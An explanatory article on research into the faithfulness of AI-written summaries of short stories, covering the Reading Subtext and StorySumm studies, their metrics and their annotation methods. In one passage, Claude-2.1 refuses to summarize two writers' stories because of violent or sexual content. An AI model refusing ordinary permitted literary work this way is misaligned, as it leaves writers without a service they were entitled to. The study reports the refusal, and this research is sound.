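# Kathleen McKeown and colleagues on the faithfulness of AI story summaries: Reading Subtext and StorySumm

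## Why summaries of fiction are hard to check

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize almost any document, including short stories. A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it and no statement misrepresents the source. Suppose that in a story Nora leaves her ring on the kitchen table and drives off before her husband wakes. The summary sentence "After a quarrel, Nora leaves her husband" is unfaithful if the story contains no quarrel. A judge can assess how well a summary reads from the summary alone, but has to compare it with the source to assess its faithfulness.

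Kathleen McKeown, a professor of computer science at Columbia University, has worked on summarization for decades. She first earned a degree in comparative literature, then a doctorate in computer science in 1982, the year she joined Columbia. In 2010, a paper she wrote with her student David Elson on extracting social networks from literary fiction won a best student paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in her field. The ACL gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2025 (Columbia University, *A Linguist of Algorithms*, 2025).

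McKeown's main co-authors on the faithfulness of story summaries are Melanie Subbiah, who was her doctoral student when the work began; Faisal Ladhak, who finished his doctorate with her in 2023; and Lydia Chilton, who is also on the Columbia faculty. In *Reading Subtext* (March 2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues had writers judge summaries of their own unpublished stories. In *StorySumm* (July 2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues presented a benchmark of errors that human checkers miss. Subbiah disclosed in *StorySumm* that she holds equity in OpenAI, whose models both studies test.

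### Fiction and news

Most summarization research has used news, which is easier to check than fiction. In *BookSum* (2021), Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues note that news articles state their facts explicitly and in a logical order, with causes and effects rarely more than a few paragraphs apart. Journalists also put the important material first. In a standard news dataset, most of the words that an article shares with its summary appear in the first quarter of the article, while in novels and plays the shared words are spread about evenly throughout the text. Someone checking a claim about a news article can often find one sentence that confirms or refutes it.

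Writers of fiction leave things out on purpose. In chapter 11 of Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*, a husband comes home after one in the morning and tells his wife to come inside. She answers, "Don't wait for me." An online study guide calls the scene a battle of wills. In *Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters*, Ladhak, Li and colleagues (2020) print that phrase beside the chapter sentences it summarizes, which are mostly dialogue. The phrase is a fair reading, but a checker has to infer it from how the couple talk to each other.

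Checking a summary of fiction often takes inference. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid people to check LLM summaries of 26 recently published books of fiction they had already read. Of 205 false claims the researchers analysed, 50.2% took indirect reasoning to refute, and the book directly contradicted only 36.8%. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business. The reader rejected this because, in the book, the father pays bribes to get his son the job the son wants.

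The order and manner of telling also make summaries of fiction hard to check. Subbiah (2023), in *Narrative Summarization*, the slides for her doctoral candidacy exam, borrows a distinction from the literary theorist Gérard Genette. The "story" is everything that happens, the "discourse" is the selection and order of the events that the text makes explicit, and the "narrating" is the narrator's influence on the style of the telling. A flashback makes the order of the discourse differ from that of the story, so a summary that follows page order can reverse a cause and its effect. An unreliable narrator is one whose account the author wants the reader to doubt. If such a narrator insists that she has forgotten her former husband but mentions him on every page, a summary that reports her claim as fact is wrong even though it matches her words.

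### Summarization research before 2024

In 2020, Ladhak, McKeown and colleagues introduced the task of summarizing single chapters of novels. They paired the text of out-of-copyright novels from the online library Project Gutenberg with summaries from five study-guide websites, which gave them 8,088 chapter-summary pairs after filtering. The chapters averaged 5,165 words, compared with 761 for articles in CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset. The summaries shared 33.7% of their vocabulary with the chapters, while news summaries shared 68.7% with their articles. The team trained extractive systems, which only copy passages from the chapter and so cannot invent events, though a copied sentence can mislead out of context. The team also tried two models that composed new sentences, but set them aside because the output was full of repetitions and fabrications.

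Kryściński and colleagues extended this work with BookSum, a collection that pairs texts with human-written summaries of paragraphs (146,532 examples), chapters (12,630) and whole books (405). The books average more than 110,000 words. The researchers scored their baseline systems with automatic metrics, which are programs that rate summaries without a human judge.

Meanwhile, news summarization looked nearly solved. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, a study of ten LLMs that McKeown co-wrote, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each summary. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.99 out of 1 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, a set of BBC articles. The summaries that came with the two datasets scored only 0.84 and 0.37. When the researchers hired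 freelance writers to produce better ones, raters found the model's summaries about as good as the freelancers'. The near-perfect faithfulness scores deserve some caution, because they come from Mechanical Turk workers, and the StorySumm team later found that such workers judged almost everything faithful.

### Memorized books and the cost of reading

Such an evaluation is hard to repeat on fiction because LLMs learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, that include famous novels and commentary on them. Researchers call this overlap between test material and training material contamination. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, measured the extent of this for 571 works of fiction. They chose short passages that contained one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name, and had the model fill it in. The passages don't give the answer away.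 One of the researchers tried the task and got 0%, and answering "Mary" every time would score 0.6%. GPT-4 restored the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first *Harry Potter* book. It averaged 24% for novels published before 1923 and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

The models also did better on the memorized books at other tasks, such as estimating how much time passes in a scene. The pre-1923 novels in this experiment came from Project Gutenberg, which also supplied the chapter dataset and BookSum. A good summary of *Emma* may therefore draw on memorized text from the novel or a study guide, so it is weak evidence of how well the same model would summarize an unfamiliar story. Kim and colleagues addressed this problem by buying books published in 2023 and 2024, though reviews of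 a new book can still end up in training data. *Reading Subtext* uses unpublished stories, which removes that possibility as well.

Human checking is also slow. Subbiah and colleagues say that reading one short story and thoroughly evaluating one summary of it can take over an hour. Whole books take far longer. The FABLES annotators had read their books before the study began, but each still needed about 11 hours to check five summaries of one book, for a fee of $200. Checking all 130 summaries cost $5,200.

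Several people checking the same summary may disagree. Researchers report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, and Fleiss's kappa compares any number. If two people each label 90% of sentences faithful, they will agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5. McKeown and colleagues call values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair", 0.51 "moderate" and 0.85 "almost perfect". A high kappa shows that people applied the same standard, but they may all have overlooked the same error.

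### How the automatic metrics work

Because human checking is so expensive, a reliable automatic metric would be very useful. The Columbia group tried most of the available kinds.

The oldest method is to measure word overlap. ROUGE, long the usual metric in summarization, counts how many of the words or short word sequences in a reference text, normally a summary written by a person, also occur in the summary under test. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, show the weakness of this approach with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". "People like visiting places abroad" shares two of its four words, while "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference, shares only one. Overlap also depends on having a good reference. In the news study, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a system's ROUGE score and its human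 faithfulness rating on CNN/DailyMail (0.54), but a negative one on XSum (−0.27), where the references were often unfaithful. An unpublished story has no reference summary, so the *Reading Subtext* team had to run ROUGE against the full text of the story.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. The language model BERT converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so that "foreign" and "imported" end up close together. The metric pairs every word in one text with its most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Averaging over the reference's words gives recall, averaging over the summary's words gives precision, and the final score combines the two. This solves the problem of paraphrase, but the score still measures resemblance, and a summary that blames the wrong sister for the fire will resemble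 the story very closely.

Trained consistency models learn to judge faithfulness directly from examples of supported and unsupported statements. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes one such model, AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Wang and colleagues, who were building a rival, showed that it could mishandle small differences in spelling and formatting. It gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and 0.02 to a correct sentence that had "2000 ft" where the source had "2,000 ft". Stories pose a more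 basic problem for this design, because the evidence for a sentence may lie partly on the first page and partly on the last, so that no single chunk contains it. Averaging can also hide one false sentence among nine sound ones.

*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces UniEval, which turns evaluation into a yes-or-no question. The model receives the source, the summary and a question about one quality, such as consistency. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". To get unfaithful summaries for training, Zhong and colleagues altered good ones by rule, swapping a word for its antonym, changing a number, replacing a name or pruning the syntax. The resulting errors are different in kind from misreading a character's motives.

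MiniCheck, a small model with 770 million parameters, was trained on more demanding examples. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 first splits a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, then works all the sentences into a document. Removing one sentence produces a second document that no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check every part of a claim and combine evidence from different places. For example, one summary sentence reports that some airlines say they can control neither the weather nor labor troubles, and that experts dispute both points. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor, so a quarter of the claim is false. MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten fact-checking datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.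 The datasets cover areas such as news, dialogue, science and healthcare, where the source usually states its facts explicitly.

A simpler method is to give a general-purpose LLM the story and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful. The prompt can ask for only a verdict, or for a few sentences of reasoning first. This needs no special training, and if the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is long enough, it doesn't require splitting the text into chunks. But the model has to judge the whole summary at once, even when the only error is one wrong detail in a paragraph of correct ones.

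The method from FABLES checks a summary one claim at a time. An LLM rewrites the summary as a list of short claims, each understandable on its own, with names in place of pronouns. A model then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and in the Columbia group's version a summary passes only if all its claims do. Kim and colleagues tested several ways of supplying the evidence. Giving the model the whole book worked better than retrieving the passages most similar to the claim. But even the best combination, which used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from early 2024 to label the claims, reached an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 on unfaithful claims. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the model flagged.) Claude confused characters, and it struggled with claims that required common sense or were about something other than the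 plot.

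## Reading Subtext, March 2024: writers judge summaries of their own unpublished stories

For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah and colleagues asked writers to judge summaries that three LLMs had written of their unpublished stories. Because the writers already knew their own stories, they took only about 5 to 10 minutes to review the summaries of one story, while the researchers, who were new to the stories, needed 60 to 90 minutes.

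### How the study worked

The team recruited writers through mailing lists for graduate writing programs, posts on X and direct emails, and screened applicants by their education or portfolio. Nine writers took part. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Each could submit up to five stories. Four writers sent five each, making up 20 of the 25 stories, and the other five sent one each. The stories averaged 4,327 tokens, and none was longer than 9,900.

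The writers earned $50 per story, $1,250 in all. They also took a risk, because the researchers had to send the stories to outside companies to be summarized. According to the consent sheet reprinted in the paper, the companies might keep the text for 30 to 90 days but said they would not train on it. The team promised to store the stories on password-protected university computers, delete them when the study ended, and ask permission before printing any excerpt. They also disclosed in the sheet that Subbiah had a financial interest in OpenAI, where she worked on GPT-3 before her doctorate. The writers rated the summaries, which were labelled by number on their screens.

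The main evidence that the models had never seen the stories is that the writers had never put them online. As a further check, the researchers measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th of a text's N tokens, perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A small version of Llama 2 gave the stories perplexities between 9.2 and 21.6. It gave the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is in its training data, a perplexity of 1.3, so it had nearly memorized the chapter. The team could not run this check on GPT-4 or Claude, whose makers don't give outsiders the necessary access.

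The researchers collected the summaries in December 2023 and January 2024 from GPT-4 (the November 2023 update), Anthropic's Claude-2.1 and Meta's Llama-2-70B, a smaller model that anyone could download. The prompt asked for a chronological summary of about 400 words with "some analysis of the story". GPT-4 and Claude could take in a whole story at once. Llama could not take in the 15 longer stories whole, so it summarized each in parts and then summarized those summaries. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. One of the writers it refused wrote, "Art is such an important tool for processing." The refusals left 73 summaries in all, and the researchers excluded them from Claude's scores.

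Writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on four qualities: coverage of the important plot points, faithfulness, coherence, and analysis (whether it correctly interpreted some of the story's themes). They also commented on each summary and ranked the three summaries of each story. Afterwards, they could optionally go through the summaries again, highlighting each error and assigning it to a category. Seven of the nine writers did this for 69 summaries and received a further $1,150 in total.

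### The ratings

| | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: average | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Claude-2.1: average | 3.17 | 2.65 | 3.41 | 3.26 |
| Llama-2-70B: average | 2.40 | 1.92 | 3.08 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4: share rated 4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Claude-2.1: share rated 4 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama-2-70B: share rated 4 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 20% |

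Faithfulness was the weakest quality for every model. The study's best-known finding is that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in over 50% of their summaries. This is based on the share of summaries that writers rated below 4, the top score, for faithfulness, which was 56% for GPT-4, 70% for Claude and 92% for Llama. Counting every rating below 4 as a mistake is harsher than the wording the writers saw. On their scale, a 1 meant that the summary included incorrect details and a 2 that it misrepresented details, but a 3 meant "mostly accurate but some details aren't clear". A writer who chose 3 may have found the summary vague but not false.

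The highlighted errors suggest that some ratings were also too high. A 4 for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct, yet when the writers went through the summaries phrase by phrase, they highlighted an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in those they had rated 4. The average was 0.87 for summaries rated 3, 1.32 for those rated 2 and 3.33 for those rated 1. The writers rated the summaries before highlighting errors, so they may have noticed errors on the second reading that they had missed or forgiven on the first. The 44% of GPT-4's summaries that got a 4 were not all free of errors, and a 4 rather than a 3 is weak evidence that a summary was more faithful.

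Summaries that the writers rated 4 for analysis also contained an average of 1.22 interpretations that the writers later marked as unsupported. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers were impressed to see the models attempt any analysis. One wrote of a summary that "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done", while another complained that a summary "completely misses the fundamental thread".

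Llama scored significantly below the other two models on all four qualities. GPT-4's lead over Claude was not statistically significant, and the writers ranked each above the other equally often. The study included no human-written summaries, so it can't show how often a careful human reader would have earned a 4 from the same writers.

### Errors and missed subtext

The categories for faithfulness errors come from research on how well children understand stories. Each category corresponds to a question that the error would lead a reader to answer wrongly, such as "What did X do?" for actions or "How did X react?" for feelings. The writers marked 104 faithfulness errors and 104 unsupported interpretations.

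| Errors marked by the writers | GPT-4 | Claude-2.1 | Llama-2-70B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
| Feeling | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |
| Character | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Causation | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Setting | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| All faithfulness errors | 16 | 26 | 62 | 104 |
| Unsupported analysis | 18 | 16 | 70 | 104 |

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that most faithfulness errors concern actions and feelings. This is true of the totals, but Llama made 28 of the 39 action errors. GPT-4 and Claude together made 13 errors about feelings, 11 about actions and 11 about causes, and causation was Claude's largest category. For the first version of the paper, three graduate students sorted 20 errors from each model, so Llama didn't dominate the count. In that sample, errors about feelings were the most common, making up 27% of all errors and 45% of GPT-4's. Llama's 15 character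 errors probably arose partly when it combined partial summaries, because it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

The study counts unsupported analysis separately from faithfulness errors. If a faithful summary is one in which the story supports every statement, both should count as faithfulness errors, which doubles the total to 208. GPT-4 made slightly more errors of interpretation than of fact. But the researchers had asked for analysis, and a model that described only the plot would have avoided the errors of interpretation by saying less.

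Many of the errors come from subtext, what a story conveys without stating it. In one story, the narrator, at the summit of a mountain, says, "The cold settled into me." The writer meant this to show that the narrator dies there, but the summary says the narrator decides to stay at the summit. The writer marked this as an action error. Someone else checking the summary against the text might well miss it, because no sentence in the story states that the narrator dies.

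In another story, the narrator's attraction to a character called Arkady shows in small remarks such as "He looked nice" and "I felt warm in the cheeks". Claude missed these clues and misidentified whom the narrator was attracted to. The researchers attribute the error to an assumption that the characters were heterosexual and monogamous, and one writer noticed a similar "hypernormative" habit in a different summary. In a third example, the summary describes a difficult relationship between a mother who almost died of cancer and her child, but the two are close and only their circumstances have been difficult.

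One writer said a Claude summary represented the "text" accurately, but the "subtext" was "either incorrectly interpreted or missing". The highlighting could record wrong interpretations but not omissions, because a missing detail leaves nothing to highlight. For instance, Claude left out that a narrator desperate for money was in debt because of a medical crisis. The highlighting did capture vagueness, with 64 marked passages across the three models.

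Several writers also objected that the models lifted distinctive phrases from their stories, which they felt bordered on plagiarism. On average, the longest run of words that a GPT-4 summary shared with its story was 5.7 words long. None of the summaries had quotation marks around copied wording.

### Unreliable narrators and flashbacks

The researchers asked each writer to confirm the labels for their story's narrative style, then compared stories with different styles. Ten of the 25 stories had an unreliable narrator. One of these narrators calls himself practical and logical but fails to explain what he means. He says he wants a "small, normal life", and later says of a girl he meets, "I think she's just like me. She loves traveling." GPT-4's summary treats his opinion of himself as fact and extends it to her, describing the two as sharing "a desire for a simple life". The only basis for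 including her is his belief that she resembles him. Her love of traveling suggests otherwise, and the reader has reason to doubt that he wants a simple life himself.

All three models' summaries received lower average ratings when the story had an unreliable narrator. GPT-4's average fell from 3.45 to 3.28, Claude's from 3.29 to 2.89 and Llama's from 2.60 to 2.45. These averages combine all four qualities, so they don't isolate faithfulness. Subbiah and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. Four people supplied most of the stories, so the difference could partly reflect which writers favor such narrators or rate more strictly.

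GPT-4 and Claude scored higher on stories with flashbacks, which the researchers had expected to be harder to summarize. GPT-4 averaged 3.61 on the seven nonlinear stories and 3.29 on the 18 linear ones, and Claude averaged 3.32 and 3.05. Only Llama did slightly worse on the nonlinear stories, with 2.50 against 2.56. Seven stories are too few to show that flashbacks help, and GPT-4's difference here was nearly twice as large as its drop on stories with unreliable narrators, so that drop should be read with caution too. Length made no measurable difference to GPT-4 or Claude, and the reading level of the prose made none to any of the models.

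*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that unreliable narrators are hard for LLMs. Brei and colleagues follow the critic Wayne Booth, who held that such a narrator is typically mistaken about himself rather than deliberately lying. Ten people with degrees in English literature labelled 817 short first-person texts from fiction, blogs, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. They looked for signs of uncertainty such as hedging or admitted forgetfulness, for other characters who contradict the narrator, and for narrators who fit a familiar type such as the naïf or the madman. Pairs of annotators agreed well, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, so trained readers can apply these categories consistently. Brei and colleagues tested six LLMs and called the task "very challenging". However, most of the texts are excerpts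 or short posts, and a narrator in a full story may reveal his unreliability only gradually.

### Can a model replace the writers?

The researchers also put the four rating questions to GPT-4 and Claude and ran a range of automatic metrics on the summaries. They compared the results with the writers' ratings using Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For a metric's scores x and the writers' ratings y,

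r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 that there is no linear relation, and −1 that one falls steadily as the other rises. The level of the scores doesn't matter: a judge who always gave one point more than the writers would still get an r of 1.

For faithfulness, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.37, followed by UniEval at 0.32, the claim-by-claim method from FABLES at 0.29, MiniCheck at 0.20, Claude at 0.05 and AlignScore at −0.04. A version of ROUGE that counts shared pairs of words got 0.28, about the same as FABLES, though it cannot tell a true sentence from a false one. GPT-4's r of 0.37 means that a straight-line relation with one set of scores accounts for about 14% (r squared) of the variation in the other. Even these figures may overstate how good the metrics are. Llama's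 summaries were much worse than the rest, so a metric could get a positive r just by giving them lower scores.

The scores also tended to be too high. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. GPT-4 overrated mainly its own summaries, giving full marks to 64% of them, compared with the writers' 44%. The FABLES method approved nearly every claim and averaged 0.99 for each of the three models. It therefore rated Llama's summaries as faithful as GPT-4's, although the writers' averages were 1.92 for Llama and 3.12 for GPT-4.

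The models did somewhat better at judging coverage, where GPT-4's r was 0.46. The test of analysis was not quite fair to them because the researchers kept the writers' wording. The top answer required the summary to touch on themes "that you hoped to communicate as the writer", and neither model had written the story. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 and Claude also sorted faithfulness errors that people had already found into categories, and agreed with the human annotators with kappas of 0.65 and 0.53.

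### Reception and newer models

The study appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) in October 2024. In June 2025, TACL announced its first paper awards, naming *Reading Subtext* the best paper of 2024 (TACL, 2025).

In March 2026 Columbia's engineering school published an article about the work, Young's *Can AI Understand Literature?* (2026). In it, McKeown argues that people should not trust LLMs as analysts until there is "careful evidence of what they can and cannot do". Subbiah says that a trained literary analyst would be consistently strong, but that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" at analyzing a given story reliably. The coin-flip description fits the study's finding that 56% of GPT-4's summaries got full marks for analysis, but the study did not test human analysts.

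The article describes the tested models as "state-of-the-art" and applies the findings to "current LLMs", although all three models dated from 2023. Young also reports that the models consistently struggled with nonlinear stories, but the ratings of GPT-4 and Claude contradict this.

Later models have made progress on some literary tasks. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models the full text of a work such as *The Great Gatsby* and asked them to supply the quotation missing from a passage of criticism. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 62.5% of 292 cases, more than human experts did, though even the strongest models had trouble with subtle literary signals. Models may also have memorized famous books, a problem that unpublished stories avoid. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tested 17 models on 236 questions by linguists and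 literary scholars, found that skill at one kind of analysis did not reliably carry over to others.

Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, studied subtext directly and cite *Reading Subtext* as earlier evidence that LLMs miss it. In one experiment, models read allegories of historical events and had to identify the event each represented. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted 26% of them correctly, and 73% when given suitable information about the story's writer and reader. The models in *Reading Subtext* received only the title and the text, so they may have missed some subtext because they lacked context that a human reader would often have.

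## StorySumm, July 2024: errors that human checkers miss

The writers in *Reading Subtext* knew the stories better than anyone, but they still found errors in summaries they had already rated fully faithful. Most evaluations rely on hired readers who are new to the text. For StorySumm, Subbiah and colleagues had several groups of people check the same 96 summaries, and each group missed errors that another group caught. The researchers presented the work in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

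### The stories and summaries

The team took 32 stories from r/shortstories and r/shortscarystories, two Reddit forums where amateurs post fiction. They left out sexual or otherwise inappropriate posts and those with fewer than three upvotes. The stories average 767 words, short enough for several groups to read all of them. The team also wanted little-known stories, because nobody was likely to have published summaries of them that an LLM could have learned from. The stories were public, however, so the models may have been trained on the text itself.

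Three models each wrote a summary of about a paragraph for every story. OpenAI's Davinci-3 and ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude-2 summarized 11 of the stories, producing 33 summaries for validation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3 summarized the other 21, producing 63 for testing. (The paper once gives this number as 66, but 21 times three is 63.) This split lets a researcher tune an automatic metric on summaries by older models and then test it on summaries by newer ones. All six models date from 2022 to 2024, so their faithfulness rates describe only that generation.

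The team told checkers to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret a story's themes instead of reporting its plot. The instructions give the example "The story paints a vivid image of human suffering." Unlike *Reading Subtext*, StorySumm doesn't count unsupported interpretations as errors, so a summary labeled faithful may still misread the point of the story.

### Who does the checking

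The researchers first compared workers from two websites for paid tasks, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Four workers from each site judged whether each summary was faithful, and a summary passed if at least three of the four approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they passed 45%.

The figures of 64% and 45% match the paper's results for the 33 validation summaries, so the comparison seems to cover only those. If so, the Mechanical Turk workers passed 32 of the 33, the Upwork workers 21 and the researchers 15. In StorySumm's final labels, only 8 of the 33 are faithful.

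Other research casts doubt on work from Mechanical Turk. Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, repeated a survey there over nine years and found that the share of unusable data rose from just over 2% in 2013 to almost 90% in 2022. They also found that many workers had low fluency and that attention checks had become much less effective at identifying bad responses. Marshall and colleagues did not attribute the rise to more workers acting in bad faith. Kay (2025) looked at pairs of survey items to which people on two other platforms mostly gave opposing answers. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, and recruiting only workers with high reputations did not help.

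Subbiah and colleagues used Upwork for the rest of the study and advise others to avoid Mechanical Turk for judging faithfulness. Screening workers does not guarantee quality either. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked in two other tasks, one on errors in computer-generated text and one on propaganda. They judged only 45.3% of the markings correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test.

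### Three ways of checking the same summaries

An annotation protocol is a fixed procedure that a group of people follow to label summaries. The team ran three protocols on all 96 summaries.

In the sentence protocol, three Upwork workers judged each summary one sentence at a time and explained in writing what was wrong with any sentence they rejected. To qualify, they had to pass a short exercise based on a story whose narrator spends an evening with a grieving friend and turns out to be dead. One sentence of the exercise summary mentioned a promotion that was not in the story, and applicants had to label all four sentences correctly. Each worker earned $100 for the full set.

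A summary counted as unfaithful only if at least two of the three workers rejected the same sentence, so an error that only one worker noticed did not count. The team called an unfaithful summary easy if all three workers had rejected the sentence and hard if only two had. Under these "annotator labels", 61 summaries (63.5%) were faithful, 14 were unfaithful and easy, and 21 were unfaithful and hard. The workers' kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would accept as proof of reliable labels.

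For the second protocol, three of the paper's authors labelled each summary as a whole. They called themselves experts because they had experience in faithfulness research, but unlike the writers in *Reading Subtext*, they had no inside knowledge of the stories. At first all three agreed on only 46% of the labels. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed, before looking at anyone else's labels. The work took about ten hours.

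The third protocol was a hybrid. GPT-4 received each story and summary and listed possible inconsistencies. Its prompt told it to name one in every case. The researchers hoped it would point to details that people tend to overlook. Three new Upwork workers read the list, briefly explained in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each item, and then labelled the summary as a whole.

### Merging the labels

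The researchers then merged the results into the "expanded gold labels". They accepted every error that the sentence workers or the authors had found, but reviewed the errors from the hybrid protocol by hand and threw out those that were not real. This left 36 of the 96 summaries (37.5%) labeled faithful, down from 61 in the annotator labels. The researchers classed the 20 unfaithful summaries that all three protocols caught as easy and the other 40 as hard.

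| | Sentence workers | Authors | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Summaries called unfaithful | 35 | 43 | 65 |
| Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 60 | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| Caught by this protocol alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | none, by the merging rule | none, by the merging rule | about 15 |

The sentence workers had by far the highest agreement but caught the fewest unfaithful summaries. They found 35 of the 60 (58%), although the paper gives their share as two thirds. Their high kappa did not reveal the 25 they missed. Part of the gap in kappa between the groups comes from the labeling format. The authors and the hybrid workers gave each summary a single label, so a disagreement about one detail could change it.

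The authors and the workers each caught errors that the other group missed. Both groups found errors in 24 of the summaries. The authors found errors in another 19 that the workers had passed, and the workers found errors in 11 that the authors had passed even after their discussions. Subbiah and colleagues judge the errors that only the workers found to be legitimate, so three researchers looking for errors had overlooked them.

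The merging rule makes precision hard to compare. Because the researchers accepted every error that they or the sentence workers reported, neither group could have a false alarm in the final count. Only errors from the hybrid protocol had to pass a review, which the researchers did themselves.

### Examples of missed errors

In one story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine and rejoices that "Her heart was mine." She arrives for dinner and finds only one plate. He stabs her, carves out her heart and eats it with pasta, as he has done to a different woman every year. Claude-2's summary introduces him as someone "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", and the sentence workers let this pass. Subbiah and colleagues count it as an error because he is luring a victim. This is debatable, since the narrator looks forward to finding "a new love" next year and the summary later reports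 the murder. ChatGPT's summary says that he prepares a meal for her, and only Subbiah and colleagues noticed that the single plate contradicts this.

All three models wrote inaccurate summaries of a story whose narrator visits their mother's grave. The narrator remembers "a sweet woman" with a witty sense of humor, but her ghost says "You brat!" and complains about her children. The narrator answers that at least she can no longer hurt them. Davinci-3 wrote that the mother still has "plenty of wit and humor", and ChatGPT and Claude-2 both wrote that the narrator finds comfort in talking to her. The opening memory seems to support all three summaries, but the later lines undercut it. Models can make the same mistake, so three of them making the same claim is weak evidence that the claim is true.

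Only the authors caught an error about a stray terrier. A girl tells him "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling that he takes the last word for his name, and the summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". A checker who rereads the story will find that the dog "knew" his name was Tomorrow, which seems to confirm the summary unless the checker realizes that the dog is mistaken.

Other errors are small and easy to miss. In one story, a woman approaches a man, who tells her that he is devoted to his husband. The husband then says, "Get lost, Karen." According to the summary, the man who turns her down also calls her a Karen. Only the hybrid protocol caught this error. Only the sentence workers noticed the error in a summary where one character forces another to throw some AirTags (small tracking devices) out of a car window. In the story, the first character throws them herself.

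Easily caught errors tend to concern the main events. In one summary, a character trades a gold coin for 15 silver ones instead of three, and all three protocols caught the mistake. The labels don't reflect how serious an error is, so a summary that attributes an insult to the wrong husband is labeled unfaithful, just like one that misreads the whole plot. This strict standard is one reason so few summaries passed.

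GPT-4's suggestions also misled workers. In a story about a family curse, Hope says that Margaret Scott cursed her father "with me as the vessel". GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed because the curse was technically aimed at her father. But Hope also says that Margaret "cursed me to this life", so the summary was right and the researchers discarded the supposed error. When a summary is faithful, every inconsistency GPT-4 proposes is wrong, and the workers have to reject them all. In the test set, they failed to do this for 14 of the 28 faithful summaries.

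The team tried two other forms of help on the validation summaries and rejected both. Workers who read a critique written by Claude caught 9 of the 25 unfaithful summaries, fewer than the 12 that workers caught with no help. Workers who read GPT-4's arguments for and against one possible error caught 16, but also marked 3 of the 8 faithful summaries as unfaithful.

### Recommendations for human evaluation

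Subbiah and colleagues mainly recommend using several protocols and several groups of people, because any one of them will probably make a model look more faithful than it is. The team would have missed 6 of the 60 unfaithful summaries without the hybrid protocol, 4 without the authors, and 2 without the sentence workers. They also recommend choosing annotators carefully, because results differed so much between Mechanical Turk, Upwork and the authors.

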